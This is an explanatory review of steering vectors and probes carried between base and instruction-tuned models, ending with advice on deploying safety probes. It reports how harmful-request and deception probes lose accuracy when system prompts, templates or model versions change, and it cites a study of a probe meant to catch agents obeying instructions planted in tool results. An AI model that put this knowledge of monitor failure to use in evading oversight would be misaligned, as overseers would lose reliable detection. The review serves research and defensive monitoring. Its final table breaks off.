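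A refusal rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that steering along four distinct directions produces refusals in different styles. A transferred vector could therefore induce refusals through a different mechanism from the one the model normally uses, in which case ablating the vector would leave the normal mechanism intact.

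### How both findings can hold

The two studies' findings for Gemma 2 9B seem contradictory but are compatible, because the chat model's refusal direction can work in the base model even if the base model's direction has little effect in the chat model. Kissane and colleagues tested the chat direction in the base model and found that the two models share a refusal direction. Du and colleagues tested the base direction in the chat model and found that it barely affects that model.

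The difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests includes refusal and everything else that distinguishes the two groups. Suppose the first dimension represents refusal and the second the harmful topic. If the base model's direction is $(1,4)$, mostly topic, and the chat model's is $(5,1)$, mostly refusal, their cosine is 0.43, an angle of 65 degrees.

The chat model's direction can still separate harmful from harmless requests in the base model. The base model's average activations for the two kinds of request lie 1.77 apart along this direction. If activations have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each dimension, that gap gives an AUROC of 0.99. Arditi and colleagues reported this kind of result.

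Ablating the chat direction in the base model changes the difference between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal dimension from 1 to −0.73. Harmful requests then no longer produce a stronger refusal signal than harmless ones, which fits what Kissane and colleagues found. Ablating the base direction in the chat model only reduces the difference from 5 to 4.47, so the model would keep refusing, as Gemma did in the experiment by Du and colleagues.

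One reason to expect less refusal in a base direction is that base models refuse less often. If $v$ contains the differences in topic, $u$ is what refusing adds to an activation, and a model refuses a share $p$ of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, then

$$r = v + p\,u$$

In the Llama models that Du and colleagues tested, tuning raised $p$ from 0.21 to 0.98. The refusal part of the direction would therefore be almost five times as long in the instruct model, even if tuning had left $u$ and $v$ unchanged.

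This cannot explain a very low cosine, however. Let $q$ be the base model's refusal rate divided by the tuned model's. If $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, the difference in refusal rates can't bring the cosine below

$$\frac{2\sqrt{q}}{1+q}$$

For Llama, $q$ is 0.21 and the lower limit is about 0.76. A value below this limit must have another cause, such as a different read position, sampling noise or a real change in $u$ or $v$.

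A researcher can reduce the imbalance by using only harmful requests and subtracting the base model's activations on those it answers from its activations on those it refuses. This cancels much of the difference in topic, although the refused requests may still be more obviously harmful. If the resulting direction worked in the tuned model and the ordinary base direction, which contrasts harmful with harmless requests, did not, the ordinary direction would have failed because of the requests used to extract it, not because tuning changed how the model represents refusal.

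### How untuned a base model is

Some base models were trained on a lot of chat data. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data may contain its refusals. A commenter on the post by Kissane and colleagues pointed out that Qwen2's technical report describes adding instruction data to pretraining, as with earlier Qwen models. Gemma 2's report describes filtering the pretraining data for safety, which could also affect how readily the base model refuses.

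Qwen's base and chat models might therefore have similar refusal directions because both were trained on instruction data, in which case the similarity wouldn't show that ordinary internet text produces the same direction. LLaMA 1 offers a test because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT, and its base and chat directions matched less well. But LLaMA 1 is also less capable and sometimes just repeated the instruction, so Kissane and colleagues don't confidently attribute the difference to ChatGPT. The base LLaMA 1 model still refused about half of the harmful requests, so ChatGPT replies in the pretraining data can't be the only source of refusals.

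### Refusal after different kinds of training

The way a developer trains a model may also affect the refusal direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base models of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods:

- SFT on example replies
- SFT on replies that first reason about whether the request is harmful
- ORPO, a preference method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies

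They computed each refusal direction as a difference in means over the same 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

In all three model families, every training method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning training. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72 over the late layers.

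Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this drop. With resampled prompts, the cosines stayed above 0.9 in Gemma and Llama. They fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in the early and middle layers of the tuned Qwen3 models, so small differences between methods at those layers may be noise.

The similarity between SFT and ORPO is some evidence that preference training by itself doesn't change the refusal direction much. It doesn't directly test the explanation Du and colleagues gave for their Llama models, because ORPO, unlike DPO, includes an ordinary SFT objective on the preferred replies, which may keep its direction close to SFT's. The training data also differed, since ORPO needs preference pairs and used its own set of 11,179 prompts.

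It is less clear why reasoning training gives a different direction. After this training, Gemma and Qwen3 wrote a block of reasoning before every answer. An SFT model starts its refusal or answer right after the prompt, while a reasoning model starts its reasoning block first, whether or not it will refuse. A direction extracted at the end of the prompt could look different only because the reasoning model hasn't yet reached the point of refusing.

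The researchers don't specify the template or the token at which they extracted the directions, so this remains possible. For Qwen3, they turned thinking mode on for the reasoning-trained model and off for the others. Qwen3's template adds an empty reasoning block when thinking is off, so the prompts may have differed too. The result for Llama is harder to explain this way, because the direction in its reasoning-trained version also diverged, even though that model sometimes skipped the reasoning block, especially for direct harmful requests.

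The choice of layer also affects these comparisons. After SFT or ORPO, the length of the refusal direction relative to the activations peaked in layers 22 to 27 in Llama and 22 to 30 in Qwen3, then fell. After reasoning training, it grew gradually through the network. A comparison at a single middle layer would therefore set a direction near its peak relative length against one that is still growing.

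Nguyen, Dras and Naseem didn't test a direction from one model in another, so their cosines don't show whether an SFT direction would work after reasoning training. Du and colleagues transferred a direction between two tuned Llama models, and it worked fairly well. Ablating the Tulu-3 SFT direction in the instruct model reduced refusals from 0.98 to 0.36, and adding it to harmless requests raised them to 0.98.

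The steering results in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* show how much the effect of a native direction varies. The researchers added refusal directions at several layers, then measured accuracy on 200 MMLU questions and how often harmful prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards succeeded. The table compares no steering with steering at a strength of 20. For these results, they steered at the layers where the direction was longest, but left out two later layers for Gemma with reasoning.

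| Model and training | Successful attacks | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Qwen3, SFT | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3, SFT with reasoning | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run. The large drop in successful attacks on Qwen3 after SFT came with a collapse in MMLU accuracy, so some of the drop may reflect general damage to the model. Llama was even more fragile. The MMLU accuracy of its SFT version fell from 35.5% to 0% at a strength of only 10.

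These differences make it harder to test whether a direction transfers between training methods. In the reasoning-trained Qwen3, steering with the model's own direction reduced successful attacks by only 1.6 percentage points, or four of the 250 test prompts. A transferred direction with no effect would have scored almost as well, so the test could not show whether the direction had transferred.

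## Persona, style and skill vectors moved between base and instruction-tuned models

Truth directions carry over well from base models to their tuned versions, at least on plain statements, while refusal directions carry over only in some models. Researchers have also moved vectors for character traits, output formats and mathematical reasoning between base and tuned models. These vectors usually have some effect in the model they are moved to, but often much less than vectors extracted from that model.

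### The first comparison, in Llama 2

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) extracted vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and compared the two versions' vectors at each layer. Their cosine similarity fell through the early layers, then for some behaviours returned to about 0.9 near layer 11.

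The high similarity at the start is weak evidence, because the two vectors would be nearly identical there if tuning has barely changed the token embeddings. The return to 0.9 is more informative because it appears after several layers of processing in both models. Later studies have steered one model with the other's vector and measured the effect.

### Persona vectors from base to tuned models

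In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from OLMo-3-7B at different points in its pretraining. They then used the vectors to steer three tuned models, each from a successive stage of training. The first stage was SFT, the second was DPO, and the third was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check.

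A base model isn't trained to follow system prompts, so the researchers adapted the persona vector recipe. They described a character called Alex, for instance as someone who intends to cause harm, and had the base model continue a situation such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". The tuned models answered in their native chat format, so moving a vector between base and tuned models meant a change in both weights and template.

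To steer layer $l$ with a vector $v$, they computed

$$h_l' = h_l + c\,\mu_l\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $h_l$ is the activation, $\mu_l$ is the average length of activations at that layer in the steered model, and $c$ sets the strength. A native and a transferred vector therefore have equal length at the same $c$, which removes a problem that complicated the refusal results of Du and colleagues.

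For each trait, a language model scored the answers to 20 neutral questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points were added to the average score by steering with either the tuned model's own vector or the vector from the final base model.

| Trait | SFT, own | SFT, base | DPO, own | DPO, base | RLVR, own | RLVR, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 32.3 | 24.0 | 17.2 | 12.6 | 19.4 | 11.3 |
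| Sycophantic | 41.5 | 9.8 | 26.1 | 7.7 | 20.1 | 7.1 |
| Humorous | 23.3 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Impolite (settings differ) | 2.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 10.3 | 20.6 | 9.6 |

In the final tuned model, the base vector had 58% of the native vector's effect for evil, 35% for sycophancy and 13% for humour. These shares are rough, because vectors from the last four checkpoints (saved versions) of the base model raised evil in the SFT model by 12.4 to 32.4 points, even though vectors from neighbouring checkpoints generally pointed in similar directions. The shortfall for sycophancy and humour is more certain, because no base checkpoint's vector had much more than half the native effect in any tuned model.

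In the impolite row, the researchers added the native vectors at layer 16 with a strength of 0.5 and the base vectors at layer 20 with a strength of 0.75, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The base vector made the SFT model considerably more impolite, so SFT had not removed the behaviour. They infer that SFT suppresses impoliteness because the SFT model's own vector had almost no effect. But that vector may be weak because a model trained on polite replies writes few properly rude ones, or layer 16 may be a poor place to steer this trait.

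There is better evidence that DPO makes the models harder to steer. The base vector for evil had about half as much effect after DPO as before it. A native vector newly extracted after DPO also lost about half its effect. It should have kept its strength if DPO had only rotated the model's own direction away from the base vector, so the DPO model is probably harder to push towards evil.

### Vectors from early in pretraining

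The researchers extracted working vectors for three of the traits after 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2% of pretraining. They conclude that vectors from such early checkpoints still steer the fully tuned model. The sycophancy results fit this conclusion, since the earliest vector raised the final model's score by 4.7 points and the vector from the last base checkpoint raised it by 7.1.

The earliest evil vector raised the final model's score by only 0.09 points out of 100. The increase is statistically significant, perhaps because the unsteered model almost always scores zero, but too small to matter in practice. Impoliteness vectors from roughly the first half of pretraining had no significant effect on the final model, and humour vectors from the same period added less than half a point.

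The early vectors did work in the checkpoints they came from, where the earliest evil vector added 9.7 points and the earliest impoliteness vector added 16.9. They may be weak in the tuned model because the directions changed during the rest of pretraining, since the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final base versions. The sycophancy vector moved least in the researchers' two-dimensional map of the directions, which may be why its early version transferred better. The final base checkpoint is usually the safest one to extract from.

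The researchers repeated the experiment with Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Vectors from the final base checkpoint raised sycophancy in the instruct version by 29.8 points and impoliteness by 28.7, but evil by only 4.5. The effect on evil may be smaller partly because the steering was weaker, with a strength of 0.3 compared with 0.5 for sycophancy and 0.7 for impoliteness.

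Some of the shortfall in OLMo-3 could come from the format of the extraction text. In the final base model, the researchers also extracted evil vectors from short dialogues and from stories. The cosine similarities between the description, dialogue and story vectors were all below 0.5, but the vectors still steered the model in the other formats. On dialogue prompts, the story vector raised the evil score by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the dialogue vector.

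A vector extracted from character descriptions in a base model might differ a lot from a tuned model's vector because of the text format, even if tuning had changed nothing. Dialogues are closer to how a chat model is used, so a vector extracted from them might transfer better, but the comparison of these formats covered only base models.

### Format vectors from tuned to base models

Vectors moved from an instruction-tuned model to its base model can work better than the base model's own vectors. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, extracted vectors for instructions such as "Format the output as JSON" or "Answer using lowercase letters only". Each vector is the difference between the mean last-token activations for requests with the instruction and for the same requests without it.

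They set the strength separately for each activation. If $u$ is the vector scaled to length one and $\bar z$ is the average projection on $u$ when the instruction is present, then the activation $x$ receives the vector $c\,u$ with

$$c = \bar z - x^{\top}u$$

This sets the activation's projection to $\bar z$, so an activation that already has that projection does not change. In a transfer, $\bar z$ also has to suit the steered model, because the two models' activations may have different average projections on the same direction.

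In four instruction-tuned models, steering raised the share of answers in the target format from around 10% to around 30% when the prompt didn't mention the format. Written instructions without steering produced 60% to 90%, so the vectors reproduced only part of a written instruction's effect.

The researchers then moved the vectors from the tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models to the base models. This made the base models follow format instructions more often, whether or not the prompt also included the instruction. In both cases, the tuned 2B model's vectors worked better in the base model than the base model's own. A brevity vector from the tuned 9B model also shortened the base model's answers, and increasing its strength shortened them further.

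One possible reason is that the base model processes an instruction without preparing to follow it. Its vector would then mostly represent that the prompt mentions JSON, whereas the tuned model's vector would also represent that the model is about to write JSON. The tuned models had a related problem, in that vectors extracted from instructions to avoid a word made that word more likely. The researchers therefore had to extract a vector for including the word and subtract it.

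These results show that the best vector for steering a model isn't always the one extracted from that model. The base Gemma model could already produce the requested formats when steered, but its own vector worked less well than the tuned model's. For the same reason, a tuned model that seldom shows a trait may be a poor source for that trait's vector.

### Reasoning vectors in both directions

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained their vectors instead of deriving them by comparing activations. They froze a model's weights, added a vector at every layer, and adjusted only these vectors with reinforcement learning on math problems. They then inserted one model's vectors into a related model and tested that model on six math benchmarks.

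The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column gives the gain from the other model's vectors as a share of the gain from the model's own vectors. In the first six rows, both models in a pair used the same template.

| Model tested | No vectors | Other model's vectors | Own vectors | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 0.5 | 9.0 | 22.7 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 0.94 |
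| Qwen2.5-7B base | 12.0 | 20.8 | 36.4 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.9 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base, different templates | 0.9 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct, different templates | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 | −0.01 |

With matching templates, vectors from base models achieved 55% to 94% of the possible gain in instruct models, while vectors from instruct models achieved only 28% to 38% in base models. However, a larger share can be a smaller absolute gain. The 7B Qwen instruct model had little to gain, so 55% was only 1.7 percentage points. In the corresponding base model, 36% was 8.7 points, although that model's accuracy without vectors varied a lot between runs.

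The asymmetry makes sense if a base model has more to learn. Suppose one part of a vector, $f$, makes the model write a complete answer in the expected form, and another part, $g$, improves its reasoning. Training gives the base model $f + g$ but gives the instruct model only $g$, because the instruct model already writes complete answers in the expected form. Moving $f + g$ to the instruct model therefore supplies everything it needs, but moving $g$ to the base model leaves out $f$. The base models' very low starting scores fit this explanation, though Sinii and colleagues don't test it.

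The last two rows show how much the template can matter. The Llama base model used a plain-text transcript that told the assistant to reason first and ended with an opening marker for that reasoning. The base vectors achieved 74% of the possible gain when the instruct model used the same transcript, but none of it when the instruct model used a chat format with special tokens. Transfer to the base model also disappeared with the chat format.

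Both comparisons use the same pair of models, so tuning alone can't explain the failure. The chat format didn't prevent steering either, since the instruct model's own vectors still worked in it. The remaining explanation is that the vectors depended on the text they were trained with. In the chat format, that text included special tokens and a system prompt asking the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box.

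Part of this dependence may come from the first word of the reply. In a separate experiment with single-layer vectors, the last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without any vector, gave about three quarters of the same gain. Which opening word helps could easily depend on the tokens just before it, which are part of the template.

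Trained vectors may be more sensitive to the template than differences in means, because training can exploit any regularity in the prompts. The persona vectors in OLMo-3, for example, kept some of their effect when both the weights and the format changed. A developer who trains a steering vector on a base model should therefore train it with the template she will use in deployment.

### Partial strength and a different layer

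A transferred vector with 35% of the native effect could be poorly aligned with the native vector, or well aligned but slightly too weak. Suppose a trait appears only when an activation's component along the native direction rises by more than 4. A native vector of length 5 produces the trait. A transferred vector of the same length, with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the native vector, raises the component by only 3.5 and has no effect. Increasing its length to 6 raises the component by 4.2, which is enough to produce the trait.

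A comparison at one strength can't distinguish these cases. Researchers should steer with both vectors at several strengths and compare the full curves of effect against strength. They can't always increase the strength much, though, because stronger steering can make a model's text incoherent. For evil in OLMo-3, Moskvoretskii and colleagues already added a vector more than half as long as a typical activation.

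The best layer may also differ between the two models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues fixed the layer for each trait at 16 or 20, so they may have underestimated transfer where tuning changed which layer works best. Stolfo and colleagues chose a layer for each instruction by testing several on separate requests. A thorough test would extract the vector at every layer of one model and add each resulting vector at several layers of the other.

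Persona vectors with equal scores can also produce different behaviour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted evil answers from the base OLMo-3 model by motive. Cruelty for pleasure was very rare with the dialogue vector, while the description vector produced more attacks by characters whose pride had been hurt. Someone who moves a persona vector to a tuned model should therefore read a sample of its answers as well as score them.

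### Eliciting or installing a persona

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training brings out one of them, the Assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues interpret their own results as evidence that post-training elicits existing personas rather than installing new ones.

Their experiments show that the base model has usable directions for the four traits, and that tuning doesn't erase them. But developers don't train assistants to be evil or impolite. If post-training had created an entirely new Assistant without changing anything else, the base model's directions for evil and impoliteness would still work, so experiments on these traits can't show where the Assistant comes from.

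*The Assistant Axis* uses a direction that separates a chat model's default Assistant character from the other roles it can play. In base models, this direction mainly promotes helpful human characters, such as consultants and coaches, and makes spiritual characters less likely. Base models therefore already have something related to the Assistant. But the Assistant is an AI model that answers users, not a human consultant, so tuning may have added to the existing character or combined it with others.

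Some evidence suggests that tuning also adds new representations. Minder and colleagues found dictionary entries in a chat model that had almost no counterpart in its base model, and many of them were active on template tokens. Both stages may contribute, with helpfulness coming from pretraining and the habit of taking the assistant's turn coming from tuning.

The evidence that training elicits existing ability is stronger for mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding one trained vector at each of the 28 layers raised average accuracy from 14.3% to 42.9%, while training all the weights raised it to 43.8%. Constant vectors can hardly contain much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. But this result comes from reinforcement learning on a model whose pretraining focused on mathematics, and it is weak evidence about how a chat model acquires its character.

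A researcher could test a persona more strictly by removing the component along the base model's vector from the tuned model's vector, then steering both models with the remainder. If the remainder steers the tuned model but fails in the base model at every layer and reasonable strength, tuning probably added something new. If it works in both, the base model already had that part of the persona and the original extraction missed it. The second result seems likely for formats in Gemma 2 2B, where the tuned model's vectors steered the base model better than the base model's own vectors did.

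## Preparing a direction for deployment

Some steering vectors stop working when the template changes, and some probes' predictions reverse under a new system prompt. A developer using a direction in a product therefore needs to test it under that product's conditions. For example, if she extracted a probe for harmful requests inside a chat template with no system prompt, but her customers write their own system prompts, she needs to test the probe with prompts like theirs.

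### Record the extraction condition

She starts with a full record of how she obtained the direction:

- the exact model version and numerical precision
- a complete token sequence with its special markers, including any default system prompt or reasoning setting
- the layer and the read position
- the texts, their labels and the rule for discarding texts
- the vector's sign and length, and any centring or scaling of the activations
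- the threshold or steering strength, and the data behind that choice

The record of a direction should include any scaling applied to the activations, which is easy to leave out. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, standardise each component of an activation using its mean and standard deviation over their training prompts. Applying their probe's weights to raw activations would give meaningless scores.

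Numerical precision probably matters least. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that, in tests of 768 probes across different inference settings, numerical noise at the prompt did not harm the probes.

### List the conditions of use

Next she lists the templates, system prompts and model versions she expects, along with anything else that changes the text before the read position. Two model versions, five system prompts, three conversation lengths and reasoning on or off make 60 combinations. She needs only nine tests to cover the original condition and each single change from it. But changes can interact, as tuning and the template can, so she should also test the full combinations that account for most of her traffic.

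She can't know in advance every prompt that customers will write, but she can collect a varied sample and keep part of it for testing only. The sample should include personas, style instructions and prompts several pages long. For a truth probe, it should also include prompts that tell the model to say something false, which help show whether the probe tracks truth or obedience to the prompt.

### Build a table of extraction by deployment conditions

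She then extracts a direction under each condition and tests every direction under every condition, using separate texts for extraction and testing. This invented example gives the AUROC for three conditions.

| Extracted under | Used with no system prompt | Used under prompt A | Used under prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| Prompt A | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.80 |
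| Prompt B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.998 |

The useful comparison is within each column. Under prompt B, the native direction works and the other two don't, so prompt B has rotated the direction. If all three had failed, the test would not show whether directions transfer, because the labels might be wrong or the activations at that position might not contain the information.

Filling in the table for a probe takes little compute. The developer runs the model once per text and condition, stores the activations, and computes each further score with one dot product. Steering requires generating new text for every cell, so she may want to test only the directions she would deploy.

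### When the scores move past the threshold

Prompt A could make the probe unusable, even though it looks harmless in the table. Suppose that without a system prompt, harmless requests score 1 on average and harmful ones 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is 2. Both averages are two standard deviations from the threshold, so the probe wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless requests and misses 2.3% of harmful ones.

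Prompt A adds 1.2 to every score, so the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same. But harmless requests now average 2.2, which is above the threshold, and about 66% of them cause false alarms. Raising the threshold to 3.2 fully corrects this.

Prompt B also adds 1.2 to the harmless scores, but it rotates the direction too. The cosine between the old and new directions is 0.3, so the two averages are only 0.6 apart along the old direction, instead of 2.

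| System prompt | False alarms, threshold 2 | Harmful requests caught, threshold 2 | False alarms, threshold 3.2 | Harmful requests caught, threshold 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 66% | over 99.9% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Prompt B | 66% | 94.5% | 2.3% | 21% |

At the old threshold, the two prompts cause the same large number of false alarms. Recalibrating the threshold prevents this in both cases, but under prompt B the probe then catches only a fifth of the harmful requests. A direction extracted under prompt B would catch 97.7%.

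A prompt can also shift scores down. If it subtracted 1.2 from every score, false alarms would nearly disappear, but the probe would catch only 34% of harmful requests. This failure is harder to notice because nobody complains when the probe misses a request.

Shire and Kim kept a probe and its threshold fixed while updating the model, and found that the probe could then flag too many harmless prompts or miss more harmful ones. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. After an update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruct version, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. After an update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of the instruct model, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, and the AUROC again barely changed. Across 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved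 in one. The AUROC did not fall enough in any of the 18 to trigger a standard check for outdated probes.

Three of these updates also changed the text that the model received. Llama 3.1 added a default system block, Qwen2.5 had a different default system prompt from Qwen2, and OLMo-2 went from raw text to a chat template. On the main test set, false alarms became 2.3 times as common for Llama and 5.9 times for OLMo-2, but hardly changed for Qwen. On XSTest, which includes safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, they became 5.2 times as common for Llama, 10.4 times for OLMo-2 and 2.4 times for Qwen. The weights changed too, so these figures don't measure the effect of the new text alone. The Qwen result shows that a threshold can still work on ordinary harmless prompts after an update but produce more false alarms on harmless prompts that sound sensitive.

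Real updates usually do more than add a constant to the scores. Shire and Kim examined 120 comparisons where the false-alarm rate had moved noticeably. Using the shift alone, they could explain the change to within a factor of 1.5 in only 32 of them. Using the change in the scores' spread as well, they could explain 103. In the worked example, if the standard deviation of the harmless scores grew from 0.5 to 0.8 with no shift, false alarms would rise from 2.3% to 10.6%.

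### Test reading at the threshold, and steering separately

A high AUROC in the new condition isn't enough, even if nothing changes afterwards, because the alarm threshold can still fail. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in the tool results it read. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold intended for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. The study's two main monitors, one using activations alone and the other also using visible features of the conversation, raised too many false alarms. Their thresholds intended for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0%.

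The test had only 38 cases, but a high AUROC can occur even when a detector catches few harmful cases at a 5% false-positive limit. The AUROC compares all harmful scores with all harmless ones, while the threshold for a 5% limit depends only on the highest harmless scores. A few harmless cases with very high scores can push that threshold above the scores of nearly all harmful cases.

Setting a strict threshold also takes more data than developers might expect. Suppose she sets it at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless examples. The chance that the true false-alarm rate still exceeds $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that chance below 5%, she needs

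$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

This gives 59 examples for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. She can run the same examples under every system prompt, so testing five prompts requires more computation but no new examples.

In a conversation, the probe may run after every message. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, ten checks give at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless conversations. Scores within one conversation are usually related, so the real rate could be lower, but it has to be measured on whole conversations.

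Steering needs a separate test, because a direction that detects a property well may not change it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering failed to correct hallucinations in all seven models tested. The developer should therefore repeat the steering comparison with native and random vectors under each deployment condition.

### Choose a remedy

The results of these tests determine which repair makes sense.

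| Fault | What the tests show | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores have shifted or spread | AUROC matches the native probe, but the false-alarm rate is wrong | New threshold | Harmless prompts run under the new condition |
| Direction has rotated under a known condition | AUROC is well below the native probe's | Extraction under that condition | Labelled texts and a full new test |
| Direction has rotated under several conditions | The same, in several columns | Extraction over pooled conditions | Labelled texts from every condition, and some accuracy in each |
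| No common direction works well enough | The pooled direction fails where native ones succeed | Separate probes | A probe, threshold and test for each condition, and a way to tell which one applies |

**Resetting the threshold** takes by far the least work. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and reset the threshold, which required no new labels. In the nine comparisons where they tested this, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, the probe with the new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, slightly fewer than the 40% it caught before the update.

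The stored prompts have to resemble the harmless requests in the product. Using live traffic instead is risky because it contains an unknown share of harmful requests. Shire and Kim tried a method that keeps a constant share of all traffic above the threshold. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of the traffic, it caught only about 20% to 32% of them, because the share it could flag stayed the same while the number of attacks grew.

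For steering, the equivalent repair is a new strength. It helps when the transferred vector has the right effect but too little of it.

**Extracting the direction under deployment conditions** removes the cause of a rotation, but the new texts need as much care as the original ones. Some of the truth probes that Jayabahu retrained learned to detect the expected answer rather than the truth.

**Pooled extraction** looks for one direction that works under several conditions. If two native directions have the same length and a cosine of $c$, the direction midway between them keeps a share

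$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

of the gap between the averages. For prompt B and no system prompt, $c$ is 0.3 and the share is 0.81. At a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, the midway direction catches 89% of harmful requests under either condition, compared with 97.7% for two separate probes. It still needs a threshold for each condition, because prompt B also shifts the scores.

Pooling works less well as the directions diverge. At a cosine of −0.45, the midway direction would catch only 54%, and two exactly opposite directions would cancel. Pooling can also extend across models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports that probes trained on several models' activations in a shared space almost matched probes fitted to each model separately.

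A separate probe for each condition gives the best accuracy when the developer knows which condition applies. She always knows which customer's system prompt is active, but she may not know that a user has spent forty messages drawing the model into a role, so some conditions can't have their own probe.

### How far pooling over styles helps

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested pooling on changes to the system prompt, using the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with an instruction in the system prompt to answer honestly and once with an instruction to answer falsely. A linear probe trained on the activation at the last token of each answer reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model.

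Kumar then added a style instruction to both system prompts, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." The other seven styles were Shakespearean, childlike, formal, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 in the 1B model, 0.759 in the 4B, 0.609 in the 12B and 0.485 in the 27B. The 27B average is no better than chance, and a new threshold can't fix a probe that ranks answers that poorly. Kumar suggests that the probes relied on small stylistic differences between honest and false answers. He also suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite those differences more completely.

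For the 4B and 27B models, Kumar next added examples in four of the styles to the probes' training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUROC rose to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. He concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data.

The added styles explain less of the recovery than this suggests, because probes trained only on neutral answers also did far better in Kumar's second experiment than in the first. The table gives averages over the four styles absent from training.

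| Model | First experiment, neutral training | Second experiment, neutral training | Second experiment, four styles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Adding styles therefore raised the AUROC by only about 0.06. For the 27B model, Kumar attributes the difference between the two neutral results to the layer, which was 27 in the first experiment and 34 in the second. If so, choosing a better layer recovered most of the performance the probe had lost. The styled examples may have helped indirectly by guiding that choice. Either way, a developer whose probe fails under a new system prompt should try other layers before collecting more data.

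Kumar also found that the probes detect the instruction to deceive rather than the deception. When the system prompt asked for a false answer, 29% to 41% of the model's replies still contained the correct one. The probes separated these failed lies from honest answers as well as they separated successful lies from honest answers, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 in the 4B and 27B models. The check for a successful lie only searched the reply for the correct answer's exact wording, so it could mislabel some replies, but such errors are unlikely to explain why almost all the failed lies scored like successful ones.

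The styled examples had the same pairing of instruction and label, so the improved probes may only be better at recognising deceptive prompts. Kumar points out that they could still be useful for flagging a model that has been instructed to deceive. But a developer couldn't use them to determine whether a particular answer is false, and adding more styles wouldn't help. She would need true and false answers given under the same system prompt.

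### Probes in production

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both described probes they built for their own products. Most of the difficulties they reported came from the length and structure of conversations.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes mostly on short prompts and tested them on prompts that could approach a million tokens and on conversations that turn malicious only after several messages. Their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini.

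| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on harmless multi-turn security chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
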